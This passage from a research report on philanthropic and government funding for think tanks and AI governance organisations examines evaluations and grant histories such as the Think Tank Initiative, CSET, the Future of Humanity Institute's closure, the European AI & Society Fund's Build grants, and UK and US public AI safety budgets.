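The programme was less successful at securing the institutes' finances. Christoplos and colleagues found that most were somewhat more stable than before they joined, but only a few had made major progress in raising other money. As the grants ended, some were returning to consultancy or losing permanent senior staff, and at least two no longer had any national staff with a doctorate. Consultancy can be useful, for example when the client is an international organisation that governments listen to. But if researchers must chase whatever contracts are available, the institute can become what one interviewee called a "research hotel", with many separate projects and little common direction.

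IDRC rated each institute's risk as low, medium or high. Over the decade, four of the 43 improved by one level, four got worse and 35 stayed the same. The evaluators argue that keeping the same rating was an achievement because funding conditions had become harder. That may be true, but there was no comparison group, so it is impossible to know whether similar institutes outside the programme did worse.

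Institutes knew from the start that support would end after ten years. Some in South Asia took more of their second grant early so that they could taper their spending. Others prepared much less, and several directors complained that nobody had consulted them about the final phase. The funders had hoped that other donors would take over, since aid agencies had promised in the 2005 Paris Declaration to make aid more predictable. Instead, some donors in Africa withdrew from shared funds that had supported institutes' core costs, and many left Latin American countries that had become too rich to qualify for aid.

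Christoplos and colleagues found little evidence that core funding had made institutes dependent on it. But they finished their report in April 2019, when the effects of losing the funding were only beginning to appear. Like the BUILD evaluation, theirs ended too early to show how institutes fare after core funding ends, which is one of the most important questions. They recommended checking on the institutes again after three to five years.

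### Was ten years the right period?

Christoplos and colleagues judged ten years "an appropriate timeframe" for transforming an institute. They thought that much time was essential for institutes that had started without enough staff or a clear role in policy debates, and useful but probably not essential for institutes that were already strong.

There is little evidence on whether ten years of funding was better than five or fifteen, because the evaluators had no group that received the same support for either of those periods. At least six of the first-phase institutes didn't continue into the second, and following them would have provided a rough comparison, although they may have been weaker to begin with. Staff numbers grew quickly in the first phase and were largely stable in the second, so the first five years may have been enough for much of the hiring. Communications took longer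 to change. Early in the second phase, fewer than 60% of the institutes' communications plans showed significant signs of being put into practice, but by the end 26 of the 43 institutes had significantly changed their capacities and approach.

First-phase grants lasted four or five years, and institutes then had to compete for a second, so none received a single ten-year grant. The first money reached African institutes in 2009 and the others in 2010, so many had closer to nine years of support. The programme is therefore evidence for two consecutive medium-length grants, with a serious review in between, from donors who intended to keep funding for a decade.

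Christoplos and colleagues also argue that nobody could have predicted at the outset which of the weaker institutes would succeed. They didn't compare early forecasts with later results to test this, and some outcomes look fairly predictable. The institutes that were most financially stable at the end had mostly been stable at the start, and 35 of the 43 kept their original risk rating, though a three-level rating would miss smaller changes.

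Transformation seems harder to predict. It happened mostly among start-ups and institutes in trouble, but some of these institutes failed. The evaluators credit much of the transformation to leadership, which funders can judge only roughly in advance and which may change within ten years. They advise funders who want steady improvement to choose established institutes. Funders who want to fill a gap in a country's policy debate will have to back weaker institutes and accept that some will fail.

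### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

While supporting the Think Tank Initiative, Hewlett also spent a decade building a field of technology policy. Its Cyber Initiative ran from 2014 to 2023 and covered computer security, encryption, surveillance, privacy and internet governance. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* reports that it began as a $20 million programme. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) reports that Hewlett eventually spent $163.6 million, including $157 million on 344 grants.

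Hewlett started with universities because few people understood both technology and policy. It gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley one-time grants of $15 million each, together 29% of all the grant money. In 2022 and 2023 it gave four institutions that mainly serve minority students $5 million to $6 million each.

In 2017, Hewlett's initiative went from spreading its money across many think tanks to making larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer of them. The main recipients included the Carnegie Endowment, the R Street Institute, the CyberPeace Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also works on AI. One grantee told Informing Change, the consultancy Hewlett hired to evaluate the initiative, that the money had let them hire people who didn't immediately have to raise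 funds for their own work.

Informing Change found that more students had enrolled in cyber policy programmes at the funded universities, and that journalists covered the subject better than before. But employers' demand for the graduates was still low. The consultants relied mainly on documents, earlier surveys and interviews with Hewlett's staff, grantees, advisers and fellow funders. Cyber attacks and privacy scandals would have drawn people into the field anyway, and the evaluation can't separate their effect from Hewlett's. The foundation says in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* that it both created a wave of interest and rode one, which seems fair.

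The evaluation came out in October 2023, just before the initiative ended, so it records what people expected to happen to the grantees. Many interviewees were confident that the university programmes would last. It was unclear whether the think tanks had enough money to continue. Some interviewees thought Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other foundations, which may have assumed their money wasn't needed. These interviewees argued that more foundations would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners from the start. Informing Change also saw a case for going first, because few foundations will risk money on work with such uncertain results. Hewlett returned to the area in July 2026 with a new five-year programme that includes AI.

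### How far this carries over to AI governance

A think tank working on AI needs the same things as one working on farm subsidies or public debt: good researchers, a reputation for independence and contacts who will take its advice. A one-year project rarely pays for any of these, so the finding that core funding helps to build them should apply reasonably well to AI think tanks. A change of government can also cut off an AI policy group's access to policymakers as suddenly as it did for FUSADES.

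The grant sizes apply less easily to AI governance. The average second-phase grant was worth about US$250,000 a year, which might pay for one or two senior researchers in Washington or London, including overhead. The two-year grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described earlier is more than 20 times as large per year. AI governance groups also compete for staff with AI companies, so a modest salary top-up is unlikely to keep people who care most about pay. The Ethiopian researchers stayed because they were free to choose their work, and core funding can give researchers that freedom anywhere.

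Many of the programme's institutes worked where foreign aid paid for much of the available research and flexible money was scarce. An American or European group that can approach several foundations might gain less from another core grant. The results apply most directly to AI governance groups in countries such as India, Kenya or Senegal. Christoplos and colleagues found that national institutes had an advantage there because officials assumed they understood local problems, which is an argument for funding such groups directly instead of sending experts from abroad.

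The pace of change is the hardest difference to allow for. The evaluators thought a decade of funding was essential for young organisations, and many AI governance organisations are young. But a funder who expects the most important decisions about AI within three years can't wait ten for an institute to mature. For that funder, the programme is better evidence for making grants flexible than for making them last a decade.

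## What grants have AI governance organisations received, and what followed?

Hardly any funders of AI governance have paid evaluators to follow their grantees for years, as Ford and the donors behind the Think Tank Initiative did. The public record of a grant is usually an entry on the funder's website giving the amount, duration and purpose, plus whatever the recipient later says about itself. None of these cases has a comparison group, so a centre that did well on five years of core funding might have done equally well on two. There is also little record of organisations that never won a grant.

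### The usual terms of a first grant

In the call for AI governance work described earlier, Coefficient Giving typically preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Renewals could be larger, and it sometimes topped up a grant early if the results were clearly good. It asked applicants who needed less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first. It also discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims, because it thinks a new group should get good at one thing before adding others.

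The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026, but it moved staff from this call to looking for important gaps themselves, and it hasn't decided when to open another call. According to Manifund, most of Coefficient Giving's grants come from its own research rather than from applications. Those grants can be much larger, like the conditional $160 million it announced in July 2026 for an organisation called Resolution.

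Some of the best-known grants in the field would not have met the call's terms. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* describes the clearest example. In January 2019 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank with a broad brief.

| Organisation | Funder and sum | Length | Core or project | What followed |
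|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | Open Philanthropy, $55 million (2019) | Five years | Core, for a new centre | Over 120 reports in about three years, then more core funding |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy, $38.92 million (2021) | Three years | Core | Funding secured through 2025, then a search for other donors |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust, £10 million (2015) | Ten years | Core, for a new centre | Research and teaching, now within a larger Cambridge institute |
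| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Open Philanthropy, $400,000 (2024) | Two years | Core | Further general support |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving, $25.6 million | Three years | Core | Became a grantmaker, with about $11 million expected in 2026 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Open Philanthropy, about £13 million (2018) | Several years | Mixed | Closed in April 2024 |
| Berkman Klein Center and MIT Media Lab | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, $14.5 million (2017 to 2019) | Five annual grants | Mostly a range of in-house projects | Courses, research and several spin-offs |
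| Algorithm Audit | European AI & Society Fund, €60,430 (2024) | To the end of 2025 | Core capacity | New staff, then a two-year renewal of €179,400 |
| Homo Digitalis | European AI & Society Fund, €72,450 (2024) | To the end of 2025 | Core capacity | A two-year renewal of €118,500 |

### CSET

CSET's founding grant was $11 million a year, more than five times the top of the range that Coefficient Giving later gave for first grants. The funder said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence services' research agency, and he recruited people with experience at the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, who would be hard to attract with a one-year contract. The funder also knew part of the team well, since CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked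 at Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy published its doubts along with the grant. It said that it might be too early to give useful advice on advanced AI, and that CSET might draw attention to the subject and provoke regulation before anyone knew how to regulate well. It also said that a new organisation would face unforeseeable problems. The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

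Matheny left in 2021 for a job at the White House. Nearly three years of the founding grant's term remained, so his successor, Dewey Murdick, did not have to rescue the budget while taking over. Good Ventures also continued its funding. It records $8 million of general support while Matheny was still in charge, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records another $38.92 million, over three years, in August 2021. *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives a slightly higher figure for the August grant, but the funder's own record is more reliable.

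The three grants totalled $101.92 million. Murdick told The Hoya that the first funding had been a risk and that the new money validated the work. He also said it gave CSET more freedom to look for the problems that mattered most to officials, and enough time to find answers that were hard to get. By then CSET had published more than 120 reports, with help from over 70 student research assistants.

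Much of what CSET built is useful for more than one report, including its data team, analysts who read Chinese, and public tools that map scientific research and the supply chain for advanced chips. In 2025 its researchers went through nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts related to AI to see which companies were supplying the army. CSET (2026) reports that this work informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, and that CSET has become the largest research organisation in the world working on AI policy. These are CSET's own claims, but its staff have had access to Congress, where two of them testified in 2025.

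#### After the large grants

CSET is still active in 2026. Its leadership changed again in September 2025, when Helen Toner replaced Murdick as interim executive director (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). CSET's staff list now gives her title as executive director. The centre began 2026 with a new research plan and a project that uses language models to organise scientific data.

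The Hoya had reported that the 2021 grant would fund CSET through 2025, but CSET's list of donors for 2025 includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. The only donors of $1 million or more were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Another 11 donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, Apple and Nvidia, gave smaller sums.

The list shows ranges rather than exact amounts, so any comparison is rough. If Open Philanthropy's $101.92 million covered the seven years from 2019 to 2025, it supplied about $14.6 million a year. The 11 smaller donors gave at most about $4.4 million in total in 2025, so Falls and Google.org would have had to give over $10 million together to match that average. They may have given that much, and CSET may also have had money left from earlier grants, so its spending did not necessarily fall. But the list suggests that CSET has not yet found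 one donor, or a few, willing to replace Open Philanthropy on the same scale.

Hewlett's support for CSET changed in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million over three years for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, awarded in March 2022. In October 2024 the foundation awarded $275,000 for 12 months. The later grant was less restrictive, because it supported the whole centre, but it was worth about a quarter as much per year. Hewlett had closed its Cyber Initiative between the two grants, so the reduction is weak evidence of what it thought of CSET.

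Researchers at CSET now help to raise money. The September 2026 job advertisement *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* lists contributing to funding proposals, reporting to funders and meeting current and prospective donors among the duties. This is normal for a think tank, but it takes time that a large core grant can free for research.

CSET has also taken money from companies with a stake in its subject. Besides Google.org, Apple and Nvidia, CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Microsoft and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, among donors of $15,000 to $199,999. CSET says it accepts money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence. Readers who distrust industry money may still find its advice on AI rules less convincing than they did when a foundation paid for nearly all its work.

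CSET's long founding grant therefore did what the funder hoped, producing a well-known organisation that survived the loss of its first director. It didn't make CSET financially secure. A smaller grant might have pushed CSET to look for other donors sooner, though probably with fewer achievements to show them.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The longest grant in the record went to Cambridge from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced the grant in December 2015. It funded a ten-year centre to study the opportunities and risks of AI, led by Cambridge with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called the £10 million grant "unprecedented"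 in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

The ten-year grant was small for its length. It provided just over $15 million, or about $1.5 million a year, for work at four universities. CSET received seven times as much per year for one office in Washington. The longer grant offered modest but secure funding for a decade, while CSET's allowed rapid growth over five years.

The centres also had different purposes. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), describes the aim as a new interdisciplinary research community with strong links to technologists and policymakers. Philosophers, computer scientists and historians worked on subjects from the measurement of machine intelligence to the portrayal of AI in films. The centre also started a master's course in AI ethics, which gives a university a reason to keep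 the centre that doesn't depend on any one grant. CSET wrote mainly for officials who needed an answer soon. A funder couldn't tell which grant was better value by counting outputs, because counting reports would favour CSET, while counting academic papers or students might favour Cambridge.

In 2023, Cambridge brought the centre into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside its centre for existential risk. The Leverhulme Trust's original ten years of funding are now ending. Teaching income and a permanent place within the university should help, but income from a master's course mostly covers teaching. The research posts are at greater risk because academics on grant-funded contracts usually need new grants to stay.

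One clear benefit of the ten-year term was that the centre could train people who were available when demand for advice grew. The centre opened in 2016, years before most governments took an interest in AI policy. A one-year grant would have required it to show results while few officials were asking for advice.

### GovAI and BlueDot Impact

GovAI instead received a series of smaller core grants. It began as a research group inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent organisation in 2021. It researches AI governance and trains people through fellowships. In November 2024, a month after another grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 over two years for general support. More general support followed in 2025.

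Some records describe the November grant as $600,000 over three years, but the funder's own page lists it as two years. The annual amount is $200,000 in either case.

Two hundred thousand dollars a year is the minimum in Coefficient Giving's call and would pay for roughly one senior researcher with overhead. One such grant could not keep an organisation of GovAI's size financially secure, but several grants that end at different times could, as the earlier calculation for three staggered funders showed. If one funder makes all the grants, however, a change in its priorities can end them all. The November grant was one payment in a funding relationship of several years, so a reader who saw only that grant would wrongly think GovAI was living on a modest two-year budget.

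BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and governance, received a single grant of $25.6 million over three years, also for general support. That is about $8.5 million a year, more than 40 times the annual rate of GovAI's November grant. The money was enough for BlueDot to plan several courses ahead and hire permanent staff. BlueDot then began making grants. Manifund estimates that it made none in 2025 and will give away about $11 million in 2026. In September 2026, BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people who want to move into careers reducing catastrophic risks.

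The core grant probably explains some of this growth, because an organisation with three years of funding can afford to set up a new programme and is a safer partner for a funder that wants to hand one over. But $11 million of grants in one year is more than the core grant provides per year for all of BlueDot's work, so most of the regranting money must come from elsewhere, unless BlueDot is spending its core grant very fast. Manifund warns that its totals may count the same money twice, once when Coefficient Giving donates it to BlueDot and again when BlueDot passes it on. BlueDot's expansion therefore partly reflects further decisions by its main funder, and doesn't show what it could have raised from others.

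GovAI and BlueDot also show that grant size doesn't measure quality. Courses can grow quickly if an organisation hires more teachers and advertises to more students. Policy research depends on a few people with rare skills, so a fivefold increase in funding may not produce five times as much good analysis.

### Why did the Future of Humanity Institute close?

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 despite large grants and a famous director. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 to study the long-term future of humanity, including the risks from advanced AI. He also led the Oxford branch of the Leverhulme centre. In 2018, Open Philanthropy promised the institute about £13 million.

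The institute's closing statement attributed the closure to growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. In 2020, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

On this account, the institute closed because of freezes on fundraising and hiring, not a shortage of willing donors. It couldn't accept new grants even if funders wanted to make them, and it couldn't replace people who left, so its staff dwindled while the sums available for AI safety were growing. Its reliance on grants still mattered, because researchers on grant-funded contracts have no claim to a post once the contract runs out. The faculty would have found it much harder to wind the institute down if those researchers had held permanent academic posts.

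The account comes mostly from the institute's side. Oxford has given little public explanation, so outsiders can't judge whether the faculty had good reasons, such as the burden of managing a fast-growing group whose work lay outside ordinary philosophy. Former staff have described a clash between an institute that wanted to hire and spend quickly and a faculty with slower procedures. Their description fits the known facts, but it doesn't explain why the two sides failed to reach a compromise or why the institute didn't move to another part of the university.

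GovAI left Oxford in 2021, a year after the freeze began, and went on to hire and raise money as an independent organisation. Other research groups stayed and could do neither. The comparison is imperfect because the strongest or most practical groups may have been the most likely to leave, but independence clearly removed one possible cause of failure.

A university host can also help a new centre, because the university's name makes it easier to recruit and to get meetings with officials. Georgetown has housed CSET since 2019 without any comparable dispute. But core funding gives a university centre only as much freedom as its host allows, however long the grant lasts. Before making a long grant to such a centre, a funder should find out who approves hiring, who can stop the centre from raising money, and whether the grant can move with the staff if they leave.

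### Projects that became organisations

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which ran from 2017 to 2022, is the only one of these funding programmes with a detailed independent evaluation. Four donors raised $26 million for it: Luminate, a foundation created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group; LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; and the Knight and Hewlett foundations. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* announced the first round of support, for nine organisations that would strengthen civil society's voice in AI.

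Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, examined the Initiative for the foundation that managed its money. They read more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and held 30 interviews. By their count, the Initiative gave about $23.3 million to 39 grantees, in three quite different ways:

| Kind of grant | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two host institutions | 5 | $14.5 million | $2.9 million |
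| Grants found through the organisers' contacts | 29 | $8.1 million | $279,000 |
| Open call on AI and the news, 2019 | 7 | $750,000 | $107,000 |

The hosts, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, together received 62% of the money, while the open call distributed only 3%. The organisers wanted to decide quickly, without an overly formal process. This approach suited a field that barely existed in 2016, but it also favoured people they already knew. Four fifths of the money supported academic institutions, and only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States.

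Several small grants had large consequences. Tattle, which helps people in India check claims that spread on messaging apps, was an open-source project whose founders had other jobs. One founder told Etulain and colleagues that a small grant from the open call let the founders quit those jobs and turn Tattle into an organisation. DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, grew from a start-up project at the think tank New America into a Stanford programme with multi-year funding from Ford. A small annual workshop on fairness in machine learning became a major academic conference.

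The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, had the most striking growth in funding. It used the Initiative's money to hire its first staff, and by the time the grant ended in April 2019 it had raised $25 million, though it had not yet published anything. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, gave $20 million of that. The early money may have helped persuade him, though he might well have given anyway. Even with this funding, The Markup stayed independent only until 2024, when it became part of CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California.

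A grant could also make a difference by funding a single hire. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union used its grant to hire a policy lawyer for a campaign against government use of face recognition. It told the evaluators that the hire had enabled it to fight for and win seven local bans. This claim is stronger than most in the evaluation because it connects the grant to identifiable votes through a specific post and campaign. But other groups were campaigning against the technology at the time, and some towns might have banned it without the extra lawyer.

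#### How much of the money led to something?

Fourteen of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing officials or companies, and ten linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven, which had received only 6% of the money, reported nothing beyond the publications or prototypes they had produced.

The 6% figure makes the programme look better than it should, because the two hosts' grants make up most of the total. The hosts did report effects, so the seven were all among the other grantees. The seven received $1.37 million, about 15% of the $8.8 million that went to grantees other than the hosts. That is still a fairly low share for a programme that was meant to be experimental, and a published paper with no visible effect by 2022 may have had one since.

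The counts could be too high or too low. Grantees supplied most of the examples, and few would volunteer that a law would have passed anyway. But some grantees had changed companies' practices and could not discuss it because they had signed confidentiality agreements or feared losing access, and the University of Regina, which advised TikTok on an experiment, never heard what came of it. The Initiative had never written down how it expected its grants to lead to change, so Etulain and colleagues had to reconstruct this at the end. They recommend that funders decide what to measure before they make grants.

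The evaluation provides at most weak evidence for choosing between core and project grants. It shows that a small, short grant can be enough to start an organisation when the founders are ready and other funders take over quickly, but it doesn't compare the success of the three kinds of grant. Like the evaluators of BUILD and the Think Tank Initiative, its evaluators finished as the money ran out. They could therefore report that Tattle and DigiChina had survived the end of their grants, but not how long they lasted afterwards.

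### The European AI & Society Fund's Build grants

The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, makes far smaller grants than CSET's. Its Build programme aims to give rights groups and other public interest organisations the basic capacity to work on AI. The fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024) listed 18 Build grants totalling €1.89 million, which ran until December 2025. As described earlier, the fund then renewed funding for 14 of 24 grantees for two more years.

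The renewals total €1.8 million, or about €64,000 a year for each organisation. At recent exchange rates, that is a little over a third of the minimum that Coefficient Giving preferred for a first grant, and roughly enough for one salary. One salary can allow a small organisation run by volunteers to set up a permanent office. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, hired its first full-time employee in 2023 with the fund's support, a director for AI and human rights on a two-year contract. The post would have ended in 2025 without another grant, but the fund extended its support to the end of that year and has since renewed it for 2026 and 2027. The post now has about five years of funding in total, though no one ever promised five years.

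The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* quotes Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that examines algorithms for bias, as saying that its Build grant paid for more full-time employees, which let it run several projects at once and lead work on a Dutch technical standard. Its renewal is worth three times its previous grant. But the grant to European Digital Rights, one of the best-known groups in the field, fell from €160,000 to €120,000, even though the new grant covers two full years.

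The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) argues that court cases and advocacy often take many years, and that unrestricted money lets organisations change plans when politics changes. When the European Commission began to propose loosening its digital rules, groups that had planned to work on enforcing the AI Act had to defend it instead. The fund also offers grantees €10,000 for joint responses to sudden problems, which several groups used to oppose biometric surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary. Another €5,000 is available for training and wellbeing. In 2025, 29 grantees requested this support, and about a fifth of their requests concerned individual wellbeing at work.

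Even with renewals, the European AI & Society Fund's grantees remained worried about funding in the medium and longer term, according to the fund's *Impact report*. The report also found that they needed sustained money to follow changes in legislation and earn officials' trust. When the fund looked for advice before its 2024 round, it found a lot of writing about good grantmaking but nothing specifically about how to renew grants fairly, according to its *What we learned from our renewals process*.

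The fund could now compare the 14 organisations whose grants it renewed with the ten it dropped, which no other AI governance funder seems to have tried. It could ask both groups for the same basic figures, such as staff numbers, income and months of reserves, and ask again at the end of 2027. The ten were probably weaker to begin with, at least in the fund's view, so the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of renewal. It would still show what happens to small AI groups when a core grant ends.

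The 14 renewals also offer a rough test of whether flexible funding helps. All of them last two years, but only eight organisations can receive unrestricted money. If those eight kept more of their staff or changed direction faster than the other six, grant length couldn't explain the difference, but the restrictions might. Fourteen organisations are too few for a firm conclusion, and the fund didn't choose the eight at random, but the comparison would take little effort.

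## What do governments pay for, and how have foundations filled the gaps?

Most of the money described so far came from foundations. Governments spend more on AI overall, and some of that money pays for work on its risks. But it goes mainly to their own institutes and to university research, so an independent think tank can seldom cover its costs with government funding.

### Government institutes

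The UK AI Security Institute studies the dangers of advanced AI and tests new models for them. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 models and had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), the science department that ran it. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allots the institute £240 million, an average of £60 million a year over the four years from April 2026. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million but did not specify how many years the money covers. If it covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

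Four years is longer than most grants in this field, but the funding is less secure than its length suggests. The department still had to agree its funding with the Treasury and Parliament every year, and ministers can change what the institute works on. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, explained in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

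In 2026 a new government broke up the department. Computer Weekly reports that members of the House of Lords asked whether the institute could keep up its momentum. One warned that a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of AI models.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the federal standards agency NIST. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NIST had $55 million for all its AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter by members of Congress who want more money for NIST. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts CAISI's budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and reports that the administration has requested $28 million for 2027.

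In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. By mid-September none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

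The 2027 financial year began in October without a budget. Congress has kept agencies at roughly their 2026 funding until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The White House budget office is preparing for an extension to 31 March (Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes its request). CAISI could therefore spend half the year at its old budget, even if Congress eventually approves the full $28 million. It would keep its permanent staff but struggle to recruit for posts that depend on the increase. Government institutes can have the same trouble planning as a think tank on one-year grants.

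### University research and national institutes

Public research budgets are far bigger than the two institutes' budgets. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most British public research money, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. But the successes the document cites, such as finding faults on railways and analysing brain scans, are uses of AI that would do little to help someone decide how to regulate it.

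AI Forge, an American programme, is closer to this report's subject. DARPA, the defence research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) created it with CAISI. According to NSF, the programme funds research on why AI systems behave as they do, how to keep them under control and how to protect them from deliberate attack. National security agencies helped choose the topics, on the grounds that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial use.

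GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists the terms. Each award lasts 12 months, and the first round capped a project's budget at $1.5 million, including overhead. Computing costs are separate. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and each may submit one proposal per round. The lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project.

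A think tank could probably join as a subcontractor, with the programme's approval, but none of the topics is about law or policy. The 12-month term would also be harder on a think tank, which has no university to keep its staff on afterwards. AI Forge expects to hold a new round about every six months, so it can take on new problems quickly, but a team can't count on winning again.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has had longer-term public funding. It is legally an independent charity. In March 2024, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* announced a new £50 million package over five years, taking the institute's total to £100 million.

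In July 2025, less than two years into the institute's five-year award, Kyle told it to make defence and national security its main purpose and to change its leadership. He also warned that the government might review its longer-term funding the following year. The chief executive resigned that September. The government had some grounds for stepping in, because many of the institute's staff had already declared that they had lost confidence in its leaders. But the award had not protected the institute's research agenda, because the new priorities left less room for its work advising public bodies on AI ethics.

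### The American cuts of 2025

In April 2025 the NSF began to cancel grants that no longer matched the new administration's priorities, and it ended more than 1,500 within a few months. It mainly targeted research on diversity and on misinformation. Misinformation research overlaps with AI policy because it includes work on how false content spreads online and how to detect it.

In the same month, the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled most of its current grants. The year before, it had awarded about $2.7 million to set up five university centres on the ethics and cultural effects of AI.

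Researchers sued, with mixed results. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered several agencies, including the NSF and the Endowment, to restore grants to University of California researchers. But in August, in an interim ruling on a health research case, the Supreme Court said by five votes to four that challenges to cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant. The study of late health research grants found that laboratories with only one grant lose staff within months when the money is late, so compensation may come too late to keep a team together.

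An executive order that August directed agencies to have political appointees review new grants and to include terms that let the government end a grant that no longer fits its priorities. A three-year federal grant on those terms is less secure than a three-year grant from a foundation that rarely cancels grants.

The administration has also tried to shrink the NSF. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the administration requested $3.9 billion for the agency for 2026. Congress provided $8.75 billion. For 2027 the administration has requested about $4.0 billion, which Congress may well reject again. But according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding was set to fall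 in 2027.

#### The fight over overhead

Federal agencies normally negotiate an overhead rate with each university, and at large research universities it often exceeds 50% of most direct costs. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a flat rate of 15%, and in May the National Science Foundation announced the same rate for new university grants. Universities and state governments sued, and judges blocked both policies. An appeals court upheld the ruling against the NIH policy in January 2026.

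For example, an AI Forge project can receive up to $1.5 million, including overhead. At a university with a 50% overhead rate, $1 million of that would go to research and $500,000 to overhead. At a 15% rate, about $1.3 million would go to research, but if the university's actual overhead stayed at 50% of research spending, it would have to find about $460,000 elsewhere.

The administration pointed out that many foundations pay 15% or less for overhead and that universities accept their money. Universities replied that foundations can pay so little because federal grants already cover buildings and administrative costs. Low foundation caps gave the government an argument for cutting its own payments, and foundations could not fill the resulting gap without raising their caps.

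### What public money tends to leave out

Governments have little reason to pay for criticism of themselves. NIST (2026) lists five priorities for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, helping people deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. A study of whether a federal agency should stop using face recognition would not fit easily under any of them. An outside group could do the study but would be unwise to rely on the same government for its salaries.

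Public money is also a poor source of funding for advocacy, so groups that want to change the law have to look elsewhere. American organisations can't charge lobbying costs to a federal grant, although they may lobby with other money. British government grants exclude paid lobbying too. There are good reasons for such rules, since a government could otherwise use taxpayers' money to create the appearance of public support for its own bills.

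Government grants to outside researchers are mostly for projects. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme at the UK's AI Security Institute, with awards of up to £200,000. The institute has put more than £15 million into outside grants in total. These grants can pay for good research but, like most project grants, they cover little of an organisation's core costs.

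International work is harder still to fund, because each government mainly funds its own researchers and wants its own companies to succeed. CAISI would be an awkward sponsor of a neutral international body because its brief is to promote American AI abroad. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper from a Canadian think tank, Harris proposes that donors set one up first.

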